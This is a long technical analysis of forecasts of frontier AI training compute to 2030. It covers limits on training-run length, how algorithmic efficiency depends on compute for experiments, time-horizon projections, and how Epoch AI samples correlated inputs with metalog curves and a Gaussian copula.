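Emberson and Edelman left budgets out of their main estimate because they believed developers could add new chips mid-run. According to the 2026 derivation, this reasoning holds only if algorithms are not improving. With algorithmic gains of 3x a year, rising budgets lower the limit on run length from 8.6 months to 6.4, even when the developer can add chips freely.

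### Have runs stopped getting longer?

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute among leading models since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found that, over this period, the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and training time 1.53x. For frontier language models since 2020, training time has grown 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

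The threefold increase in run length in the 2024 forecast is based on a slower trend of 1.2x a year, for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Six years of growth at 1.4x a year would multiply run length by 7.5. The 72 days that the forecast gave for Llama 3.1 would then become almost 18 months, far longer than any of the limits that include algorithmic progress.

Emberson and Edelman extended the 1.4x trend until it reached the 8.6-month limit. They estimated that this would happen in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Their central figures imply that the trend line was at about 4.6 months in July 2025. From there, algorithmic gains of 6x a year would have brought the date forward to early 2026, and gains of 2x a year would have delayed it to mid-2028.

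To obtain the interval, Epoch AI sampled the growth rate of run length and the limit independently. The theory behind the limit suggests that they should be linked. If algorithms improve quickly, the limit is low, and developers also have less reason to keep lengthening their runs. A lower limit brings forward the date when run length reaches it, and slower growth delays that date, so the two effects partly cancel. Independent sampling ignores this and probably makes the interval too wide.

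The recorded run lengths of the largest models raise a bigger problem for the projection. In Epoch AI's list, training time rises from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 95 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and then stays about level:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 days |
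| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 90 days |

Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. The list ends in July 2025, and evidence about later models is indirect. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest run so far. That run would have taken about 110 days on 100,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation. The run would have been shorter with more chips or with 8-bit arithmetic, and longer at lower utilisation. Extending the 1.4x trend to September 2026 would instead give a run of almost seven months.

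These data points are few, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra could be off by a large factor, but they suggest that run length among the largest models grew mostly before 2023. If so, the limit in May 2027 matters less than it seems, because the leading runs are not on course to reach it by then.

For the 2030 forecast, how much longer training runs can get matters more than when they reach the limit. Going from 110 days to 8.6 months would multiply training compute by 2.4. The factor would be 1.6 with the limit for algorithmic gains of 6x a year, and 3.3 with the limit for gains of 2x a year. Reaching 2e29 FLOP requires about 200 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, so nearly all of the increase has to come from more and better hardware.

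If runs stop getting longer, compute growth will slow unless developers add hardware faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in frontier training compute at 4.8x a year. For runs of a fixed length on the same hardware, it would have been 3.2x (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x). Developers could make up the difference with larger clusters or by training across several of them, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Either way, they would need more chips and power at the same time, which would bring them closer to the other two ceilings.

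### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023 researchers compared the theory with 95 training runs and concluded that developers had not been trading training time against better hardware. If they had, the longer runs in any given year should have used chips with worse price-performance, but the researchers found no such pattern. The average run used a GPU model that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. Longer runs got more operations per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training for longer. The results were similar for runs above 1e20 FLOP.

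Part of the explanation is that hardware doesn't improve smoothly. Manufacturers release a new generation every year or two, so a developer who waits two months will usually buy the same chip. The theory also assigns the whole price of the chips to one run. But the owner can use them afterwards to train other models or serve customers, which makes short runs much less wasteful than the formula implies.

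Sevilla and colleagues had already offered a reply that does not depend on how developers make decisions. Many laboratories start runs at different times and train for different lengths, so in any quarter, they argued, the laboratory that releases the model with the most compute will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. Competition would then keep the runs of leading models near that length even if nobody had calculated it. The longest language-model run in Epoch AI's list, for Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, lasted 180 days, which is at least compatible with an upper limit.

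The reply supports the limit better than it supports the link between progress and run length. Leading runs last three or four months, which is so far below 8.6 months that many other theories would allow them too. Competitive pressure towards the best length is also weak, because a three-month run yields two-thirds of the maximum and frees the chips for other work. Developers probably care more about releasing a model before their rivals.

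If the pace of algorithmic progress doubles and the limit on run length drops from twelve months to six, a developer planning a nine-month run has a reason to shorten it, but one planning a three-month run does not. The negative correlation between the pace of progress and run length is therefore likely to be weak while runs stay at their present length and to become stronger if they approach the limit.

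### Training longer when chips or power are short

Scarce power gives developers a reason to train for longer, because a developer with half the power can do the same training in twice the time. Epoch AI used this trade-off in its 2024 forecast, calculating that a single 5-gigawatt campus could support a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 if training lasted more than 300 days.

A 300-day run exceeds the 8.6-month limit, but at the 2025 rates it loses only about 1% of the attainable effective compute per dollar. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the loss is 16%. A developer that could not get a larger grid connection might accept either loss, but slower progress makes it easier to make up for a power shortage by training longer.

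Some developers with less hardware seem to have trained for longer. Falcon-180B's 180-day run used 3.8e24 FLOP, so it ran at about a tenth of the computing speed OpenAI used for GPT-4. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days at about the same speed as Falcon, while xAI trained Grok 3 in 90 days at almost 200 times that speed. Commercial pressure could also explain the difference, since a company competing for the lead loses more from a late release than a research institute does.

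In the derivation, scarcity affects the best length of a training run only through growth rates. A developer with few chips has the same best length as one with many if both can expand at the same rate. With 2025 rates and all chips bought at the start, the computing speed a developer can afford grows 4.7x a year, and the best length is 4.5 months. If shortages hold that growth to 2.3x, the rate at which Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow, the best length rises to 6.2 months because waiting adds less computing speed.

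If a developer needs a fixed amount of total compute, such as 2e29 FLOP, a shortage that halves its computing power doubles the length of the run. Real decisions probably fall between this case and the previous one, because developers care about both the size of the model and its release date.

There are two reasons to expect longer training runs when chip efficiency, measured in operations per watt, grows slowly. A given power supply runs fewer H100-equivalents, so developers have more need for extra time, and they gain less by waiting for the next chip. Epoch AI also assumed a negative rank correlation, of −0.7, between run length and growth in chip efficiency.

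Run length also depends negatively on the supply of power and chips, which makes the forecast narrower. Futures with little power tend to have longer runs, which raises their compute ceilings, while futures with plenty of power can have shorter runs. A forecaster who samples run length and power independently will include too many futures in which a developer with very little power finishes training after two months.

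### Reinforcement learning and reused models

So far a run has meant a single process that starts with one method and ends with a finished model, but developers now train models in stages. Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, the usual measure of prediction error, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

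When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so forecasters could ignore the later stages of training, but they no longer can. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

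The similar losses suggest that OpenAI could reach o3's performance without a better pretrained model. When a developer builds a new model on an old base in this way, a forecaster can measure only the new training, or can measure from the first day of pretraining and include months when no chips were working on the model. The standard definition of training compute covers both pretraining and the new training, so a forecaster should count the time that chips spent on either one and leave out the gaps.

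Counting the gaps in training can make a run much longer. Epoch AI lists a run of 296 days, ending in 2019, for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI restarted training several times and changed the network along the way, and the time actually spent training was about 180 days.

Training in stages also weakens the argument for a limit on the length of a run. The formula 1/(g_H + g_S) assumes that the developer can't change its method after the run starts. A developer that pretrains for four months and then spends six on reinforcement learning can use the latest methods and chips for the second stage. Each stage loses value as its method ages, so the limit applies to each stage separately and the total can be longer. If a developer could apply every improvement to a model already in training, it would gain nothing by delaying the start, and there would be no best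 length.

Current practice lies in between. A new network design usually means pretraining from scratch, but developers can add better data or better reinforcement learning to an existing model. Faster progress therefore shortens a run only to the extent that it comes from improvements that require starting over. A forecaster who counts all stages as one run should allow for longer runs than the formula gives and tie their length less closely to algorithmic progress.

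## How algorithmic efficiency gains depend on compute

Better training methods don't increase the number of operations that a power supply or a stock of chips allows, so a forecast of training compute can mostly leave them out. A forecast of effective compute has to include them, and it has to assume how fast algorithms would improve if compute grew more slowly than expected. Developers find better methods largely by running experiments on the same kinds of chips that they use for training runs. A shortage of chips or power could therefore slow growth in both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

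### Three assumptions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites trends of 4.5x a year in training compute and 3x a year in algorithmic efficiency. Together these raise effective compute 13.5x a year.

A forecaster who treats algorithmic efficiency and compute as independent assumes that efficiency will keep improving 3x a year whatever happens to compute. This assumption would make sense if algorithmic progress came mostly from ideas that take little compute to test.

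Forecasters can also fix the ratio between the two trends. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year while training compute grows 4.5x, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 4.5, or 0.73, so each tenfold increase in compute comes with a 10^0.73, or about 5.4x, gain in efficiency. Effective compute is then proportional to training compute to the power of 1.73, and if compute stopped growing, algorithms would stop improving. The ratio depends on what counts as an algorithmic gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining, such as tool use and better prompting, are worth a further 3x a year. Including these raises the gain for each tenfold increase in compute to 29x.

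The remaining option is to model research itself as a process in which experiments use compute and produce better algorithms. In such a model, a compute slowdown also slows algorithmic progress, but not immediately.

Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, so that compute grows 2.1x a year (the square root of 4.5) instead of 4.5x. After four years, compute has risen 20x instead of 410x. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, algorithms still improve 3x a year, or 81x in four years, and effective compute rises about 1,600x. If the ratio between the two logarithmic growth rates is fixed, algorithms improve only 1.7x a year, or 9x in four years, and effective compute rises about 180x. Without the slowdown, effective compute would have risen about 33,000x.

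### Experiments as an input

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adapt a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute that developers use for experiments. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β greater than zero

The exponent λ measures how much a larger experiment budget helps. If λ is 1, twice the compute produces improvements twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

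g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_A and g_E are the logarithmic growth rates of A and E. Halving the growth of experimental compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency, just as a fixed ratio does. With growth of 4.5x and 3x a year, λ/β is 0.73.

The lag arises because the developer keeps its existing chips when compute growth slows. On the first day of the slowdown, it can run as many experiments as the day before, and algorithms are still improving 3x a year. If λ is 1, that pace makes further improvements 4.5 times as hard to find each year, while experimental compute now grows only 2.1x a year. Progress slows until the difficulty also rises 2.1x a year, which happens when algorithms improve 1.7x a year.

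The table shows the growth in effective compute since the start of the slowdown, with λ set to 1 in the research model.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13.5x | 180x | 33,000x |
| Slowdown, independent algorithms | 6.4x | 41x | 1,600x |
| Slowdown, research model | 5.0x | 21x | 300x |
| Slowdown, fixed ratio | 3.7x | 14x | 180x |

In the research model, algorithms improve 2.4x in the first year of the slowdown, 1.9x in the second and 1.8x in the third and fourth. This rate approaches the fixed-ratio rate, but the developer keeps the extra gains from the early years, so effective compute stays about 1.6 times as high as under the fixed ratio. If λ is 0.5, algorithms respond more slowly, and effective compute reaches about 420x after four years. With λ at 1, the research model is closer on a logarithmic scale to the independent case after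 one year and to the fixed-ratio case after two.

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months and use the long-run result directly. In the example, with λ at 1, the half-life is about 11 months, which is short enough to ignore in a forecast for 2035 but not in one for 2028.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues used the long-run result to forecast time horizons, a measure of AI capability from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, and training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research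 compute.

For past compute, they estimated OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, excluding the cost of serving users, from its non-profit tax filings and data from Epoch AI. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the historical rate. Projected compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

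Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. In a version of the forecasting model that includes diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

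The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a straight-line fit with the same slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model split its compute between model size and data. This supports a stable relationship between compute and time horizon. The test can't show that experiments drive algorithmic progress, because algorithms don't vary within a family.

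### Researchers and rival uses of chips

The equation leaves out researchers. It assumes that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting progress, which also excludes a scenario in which AI systems speed up research without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which compute and staff jointly determine progress:

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × g_E + α × g_L]

Here g_L is the growth rate of research staff and α is their weight. If α is 0.67, λ/β is 0.95 and staff grows 1.6x a year, as estimated for OpenAI, halving compute growth lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

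That small change understates the change in algorithmic progress, because time horizons also depend on compute directly. If compute had been growing 4.5x a year, the same values imply that halving its logarithmic growth slows algorithmic progress by only 31%. In the four-year example, effective compute would then rise about 430x, even without a lag. Staff may be growing faster than assumed here. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth of 2x to 3x a year at leading laboratories. If staff grew 2.5x a year, algorithmic progress would slow by 22%, and effective compute would rise about 610x.

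These figures assume that hiring continues as before, but whether it does depends on why compute slowed. A loss of investor confidence would cut budgets for both chips and researchers, and the result would return to about 180x. A shortage of grid connections would not affect hiring, at least for a while. A forecaster therefore needs to simulate the cause of slow compute growth to estimate how much algorithmic progress should slow with it.

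Developers also have to divide their chips between training runs and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took 90%. OpenAI could therefore have doubled its final training compute by giving up about a ninth of the compute it used for experiments. For a few years, the largest runs could grow faster than a developer's total compute while slowing algorithmic progress only a little.

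This reserve would run out well before training runs reached the compute ceilings in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. The forecast assumes that the best-supplied company puts 80% of its power into one run, which leaves at most 20% for experiments and for serving customers. If the share for experiments fell from 90% to 20%, it would shrink by a factor of 4.5, which is about a year's growth in compute at the recent pace. In the research model with λ at 1, algorithmic progress would immediately slow from 3x a year to about 1.3x, and it would recover only as the company's total compute grew or the run ended. A developer that trained at the ceiling would therefore have more compute for that run, but its next model would have worse algorithms than if it had kept more compute for experiments.

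### Methods that pay off at scale

Some methods save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Their benefits depend on the size of the final run as well as on the experiments that led to the methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that the algorithms behind language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the changes they tested cut the compute needed by less than 10x. Including estimates from other research for the methods they couldn't test brought the total to about 76x.

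They then compared two network designs at several scales: the transformer, which current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger run. Extending these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, about the scale of a notable model in 2023, gives a gain of 352x for an early form of the transformer. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributes 3.7x at that scale, and its advantage over the previous rule also grows with compute.

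Including the smaller improvements, the total is 3,360x. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the two changes whose value grows with scale. The figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's curve falls.

If this account is right, a slowdown in training compute would immediately reduce algorithmic gains, because existing methods would stop becoming more valuable. It would also make new methods harder to find, because a design that helps only in very large runs may look unpromising in the small experiments researchers have the compute to run.

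However, earlier work found little sign of this effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000x estimate, tested whether better algorithms had changed how quickly models improve with scale. The changes were close to zero, and the paper's main model leaves the effect out. But the data came from published models, and newer ones also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to distinguish a method that works better at larger scales from steady progress over time. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training old and new designs at the same scales, though they did so only for small models.

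Progress at a fixed, modest scale also seems faster than their small-scale results suggest. A 76-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year for a fixed target. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the periods differ and training time can also fall when software uses the chips more fully.

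The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a series of increasingly large transformers against LSTMs, algorithmic efficiency appeared to grow 63% a year. Measured against a simpler transformer, the same models had a constant 2x advantage. Choosing an early base year for effective compute therefore makes algorithmic gains look larger and more dependent on compute.

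Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that developers probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months, which leaves little time for growing compute to inflate the measured gain. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model on 1e25 FLOP one year and a better one on 3e25 FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3x. If the company had kept training compute at 1e25 FLOP, the new methods would have given a 2.5x gain. On these numbers, about three-quarters of the gain, measured in logarithms, would remain if training runs stopped growing, whereas a fixed ratio between efficiency gains and compute growth would predict no gain.

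### Scarcity and revenue

A shortage of compute also makes efficiency more valuable. A developer that can't get more chips has more reason to have its researchers work on reducing the cost of training, while one with plenty of chips can tolerate waste. A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, says the developers of Grok 3 and Llama are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. The commenter thinks the post's estimate of 60x a year comes mainly from comparing later models with these, which makes algorithmic progress look very fast.

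It is unclear how far extra research effort can replace missing chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, a developer whose research compute fell by half would need about 1.8 times as much labour to keep the same pace.

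Algorithmic progress also leads to more compute. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. Better tools for researchers have a similar effect. In Tadepalli's formula, AI assistance that triples the output of research labour speeds up progress by 1.8x if research compute stays the same, and by 3x if the company also triples its research compute. The company therefore has a reason to buy more chips when its algorithms are improving fastest. Models of automated research include the full feedback loop between algorithms and compute.

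Revenue and research tools make training compute and algorithmic efficiency rise together, while compute scarcity and shorter training runs (which become more attractive when algorithms improve quickly) tend to make one rise more slowly when the other rises faster. The positive links are probably stronger over several years, because revenue affects the whole budget. During a power shortage lasting a year or two, extra revenue can buy little additional compute, so the reward for efficiency matters more.

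### Two trends over the same years

Since compute and algorithms have improved over the same years, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to better models. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues shows the problem clearly. In their model, time horizons grow at a rate of γ × (g_C + g_A), where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Solving for algorithmic progress gives

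g_A = (growth rate of time horizon) / γ − g_C

With γ estimated at about 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen families, g_A comes to 1.27, or 3.5x a year. The 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

This equation subtracts compute growth, so overestimating compute growth means underestimating algorithmic progress by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that effective compute has grown 13.5x a year. If training compute grew 4.5x a year, algorithms improved 3x, but if it grew only 3.5x, they improved about 3.9x. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −1 if the growth in effective compute is known exactly, and about −0.7 if it has an independent error as large as the one in compute growth.

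These errors cancel in a forecast that extends both trends, because growth of 13.5x a year gives 33,000x after four years however it is divided between compute and algorithms. They matter when a forecaster changes one trend but not the other. If compute growth halves on a log scale and algorithmic progress is independent of it, effective compute rises 1,600x with the first division and 2,700x with the second. If algorithmic progress keeps a fixed ratio to compute growth, effective compute rises about 180x with either division, because total growth also halves.

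Errors in estimates of past growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency are negatively correlated, but this is compatible with a positive link between compute and algorithmic progress in the future. A single correlation coefficient can't represent both relationships, and a forecaster who averaged them might get a value near zero and conclude that the inputs were independent. It is better to sample the two historical growth rates with a negative correlation, then make algorithmic progress depend on compute within each simulated future.

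### Current estimates

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress differ considerably, partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, without assuming anything about how capability relates to compute. Their estimate of about 6x a year therefore depends less on assumptions about pretraining than estimates based on prediction error alone, but it still requires figures for each model's training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of 10x a year for the whole training process.

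The last column of the table applies each rate to the four-year slowdown. It shows how many times higher effective compute would be if algorithms were independent of compute than if the ratio were fixed.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures | Independent ÷ fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pretraining, 2012–2023, reconstructed from individual methods | 4 |
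| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | Pretraining, from published models | 9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | All training, judged by time horizon | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | All training, judged by benchmarks | 36 |
| 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 10x | All training | 100 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that all imply that costs halve every six to eight months. Two concern training efficiency, but the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which falls largely because developers train small models to imitate large ones. A forecaster who treated the three as independent confirmation of one rate would be too confident in it.

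In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. With compute growing 4.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, algorithms would account for only 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Their share would be 54% at 6x and 60% at 10x, so his statement fits the higher estimates better.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. If outsiders estimate that a model used twice as many FLOP as it did, they underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by a factor of two. A constant error would not affect the growth rate. But if estimates were accurate for a company's models in one year and double the true figure two years later, measured algorithmic progress of 3x a year would really have been 4.2x.

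Anthropic's figure of less than 1e26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, as the LessWrong user backslashN notes, so the company did not simply move computation to a stage that the total leaves out. But a developer can still gain from using more of that compute for reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Some of that improvement may have come from additional compute for reinforcement learning, which an analysis based on pretraining alone would count as better algorithms.

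Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his view that algorithms have dominated, because a company can use little compute for each final training run and a great deal for the experiments that determine how to do it. At 2024 prices for H100s and electricity, chip time and power for a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. You puts Anthropic's total computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. Much of that pays for serving customers, and Anthropic has not published how much goes to experiments. If the share is large, a chip shortage could considerably slow Anthropic's algorithmic progress while leaving it more than enough chips for another run of the same size.

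## The correlations in Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, and how they are sampled

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 takes power, chip production, run length and data as inputs. It counts only training compute, so algorithmic efficiency is not an input. Nine rank correlations represent most of the dependence between the inputs. The forecast appears in Sevilla et al. (2024), *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which lists these correlations in an appendix with a short reason for each.

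The model combines the inputs with a Gaussian copula. A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables move together, apart from the distribution of each one. A Gaussian copula takes this part from the normal distribution and lets the forecaster give each input any distribution at all. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distribution for each input.
2. Choose a rank correlation for each pair of inputs.
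3. Draw one normally distributed number per input, with matching correlations between the numbers.
4. Turn each number into a percentile.
5. Read each input's value off its own distribution at that percentile.

The computer then puts the values through the formulas for the compute ceilings and repeats steps 3 to 5 thousands of times.

### Fitting a curve to three guesses

In step 1, the curve that Epoch AI fitted to each input's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles is a metalog, from a flexible family that Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016. Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019), in *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, give its formula, which runs from a percentile y (between 0 and 1) to the value at that percentile. The first three terms are enough for three guesses:

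M(y) = a₁ + a₂ × ln(y / (1 − y)) + a₃ × (y − 0.5) × ln(y / (1 − y))

At y = 0.5 the second and third terms vanish, so a₁ is the median, while a₂ sets the width. With only the first two terms, the curve is a symmetric logistic distribution, according to *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, a manual page for the modelling program Analytica. The third term skews the distribution to one side. Each of the three guesses gives one linear equation in the three coefficients, so the curve passes through all three guesses exactly.

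Epoch AI also limited the curves so that percentages stay between 0 and 100 and yearly growth factors stay above 1. To apply a lower limit, the forecaster fits the metalog to the logarithm of the distance from the limit. For US data-centre power, the guesses are 10%, 15% and 30% growth a year, so the growth factors are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 above the limit of 1. Fitting the curve to ln 0.10, ln 0.15 and ln 0.30 gives a₁ = −1.897, a₂ = 0.250 and a₃ = 0.164. At the 90th percentile, the formula then gives −1.204, which matches ln 0.30.

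Outside the range of the guessed percentiles, the result depends on the shape of the curve. With the lower limit, 1% of simulated futures have power growth above 68% a year. Without it, with a metalog through the same three guesses, the top 1% starts at 49% a year. The limit therefore makes very fast growth more likely, even though it only rules out shrinkage. Growth of 68% a year for six years would take US data centres from 40 gigawatts to about 900, or three-quarters of the country's generating capacity in 2024. The model prevents such results by capping data-centre power based on a projection of total US capacity.

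Some sets of guesses have no valid metalog, because the fitted curve would fall as the percentile rises. For a three-term curve through the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, this happens when the median is less than about a sixth of the way in from either end of the range. The median guess for power growth is comfortably farther than that from both ends.

### Drawing a correlated pair

The correlations in Epoch AI's table are rank correlations, but step 3 needs the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between normal variables. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the conversion:

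r = 2 × sin(π × ρ / 6)

The rank correlation ρ and the corresponding r are close. A ρ of 0.3 becomes an r of 0.313, 0.5 becomes 0.518, and −0.7 becomes −0.717. Ranks are useful for stating the assumption because they do not depend on the shape of either distribution. For example, stretching the upper tail of an input changes its values but not their order.

Take power growth and chip production growth, to which Epoch AI gave a ρ of 0.5. Suppose the computer draws two independent standard normal numbers, 1.00 and −0.50. It keeps the first for power and mixes the two for chips:

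0.518 × 1.00 + √(1 − 0.518²) × (−0.50) = 0.09

The square root keeps the variance of the mixture at 1. In a standard normal distribution, 1.00 is at the 84th percentile and 0.09 is at the 54th. On the power curve, the 84th percentile is growth of 25% a year. For chips, the 10th and 90th percentiles are growth of 30% and 100% a year. If we assume a median of 60% for illustration, the 54th percentile is 62%.

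If the two inputs had been independent, the draw of −0.50 would have put chip production at the 31st percentile, or 47% growth. Because the draw for power was high, the correlation raised chip production from below its median to just above it. Over many draws, each input still follows its own distribution, and the correlation affects only which values tend to occur together.

With more than two inputs, the computer arranges the converted correlations in a square table, the correlation matrix. It then uses the Cholesky decomposition to factorise this matrix into a triangular matrix that mixes all the inputs at once. For two inputs, the triangular matrix contains the 0.518 and the square root above.

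### Reordering the draws instead

Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published another method in 1982, which many risk-analysis programs use. It draws every input independently, then reorders the values so that their ranks match those in a table of normal scores with the desired correlation. Suppose four draws of power growth, from lowest to highest, are 10, 15, 20 and 30%, and four draws of chip growth are 35, 45, 50 and 90%. If the table's chip scores rank first, third, second and fourth when its power scores are in ascending order, the method rearranges the chip values to 35, 50, 45 and 90%. Each resulting pair, such as 15% power growth and 50% chip growth, is one simulated future.

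Reordering leaves the drawn values unchanged, so it preserves features of the sample such as an even spread over the percentiles. Vose Software, which makes risk-analysis tools, explains in *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* that the method uses normal scores because they give an elliptical scatter plot, while correlating the ranks directly gives one that is pinched in the middle and fans out at the ends.

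With few draws, the sampled correlations only approximate the requested ones. *Working With Samples*, the manual of the programming library aggregate, gives an example with 20 draws from four distributions, where the requested correlation between one pair is 0.4 and the resulting ordinary correlation is 0.26. The gap is usually small with thousands of draws. Reordering with normal scores produces essentially the same dependence as a Gaussian copula. Exponential or uniform scores can give the same correlation coefficient but a very different joint distribution, and the difference matters most when several inputs are extreme at once.

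### The nine assumptions

| Pair of inputs | ρ | Epoch AI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of US data-centre power and growth of chip production | 0.5 | Large investments in chips would bring investments in power |
| Growth of US data-centre power and power of the largest campus | 0.5 | The opening of large data centres suggests that total demand is growing faster |
| Growth of US data-centre power and bandwidth between data centres | 0.3 | Large efforts to expand power would probably extend to bandwidth |
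| Run length and growth of US data-centre power | 0.5 | If power is a large constraint, developers will train for longer |
| Run length and growth of chip production | 0.5 | If chip manufacturing is a large constraint, developers will train for longer |
| Run length and growth of chip efficiency | −0.7 | If chips improve slowly, runs could get longer |
| Stocks of text and image data | 0.7 | A large stock of one kind of data makes large stocks of the others likely |
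| Stocks of image and video data | 0.7 | Same reason |
| Stocks of video and text data | 0.7 | Same reason |

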